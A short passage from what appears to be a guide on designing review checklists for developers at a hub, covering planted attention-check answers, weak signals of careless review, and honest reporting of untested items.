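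The form could also include one answer that the hub knows is dangerous, as long as developers know in advance that the form contains such checks. Anyone who marks that answer safe either did not read it or did not understand the note. The hub should ask a few of these people which it was, because those who misunderstood need a clearer note.

Other signs are weaker. Identical text on hundreds of cards may come from a training tool, and someone who marks 30 answers in 40 seconds may have read them earlier. A hub can use these signs to help decide which forms to audit, but it shouldn't punish anyone based on them.

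If someone ran no tests, writing "nothing" in the blank for tests must count as completing the item, or people will be tempted to invent results. If audits keep finding that people tick an item without doing it, the writer should return to step 2 and look for a tool that can do it instead, or drop the item and use the time for something else. Items protected by the rule for grave risks can't be dropped.
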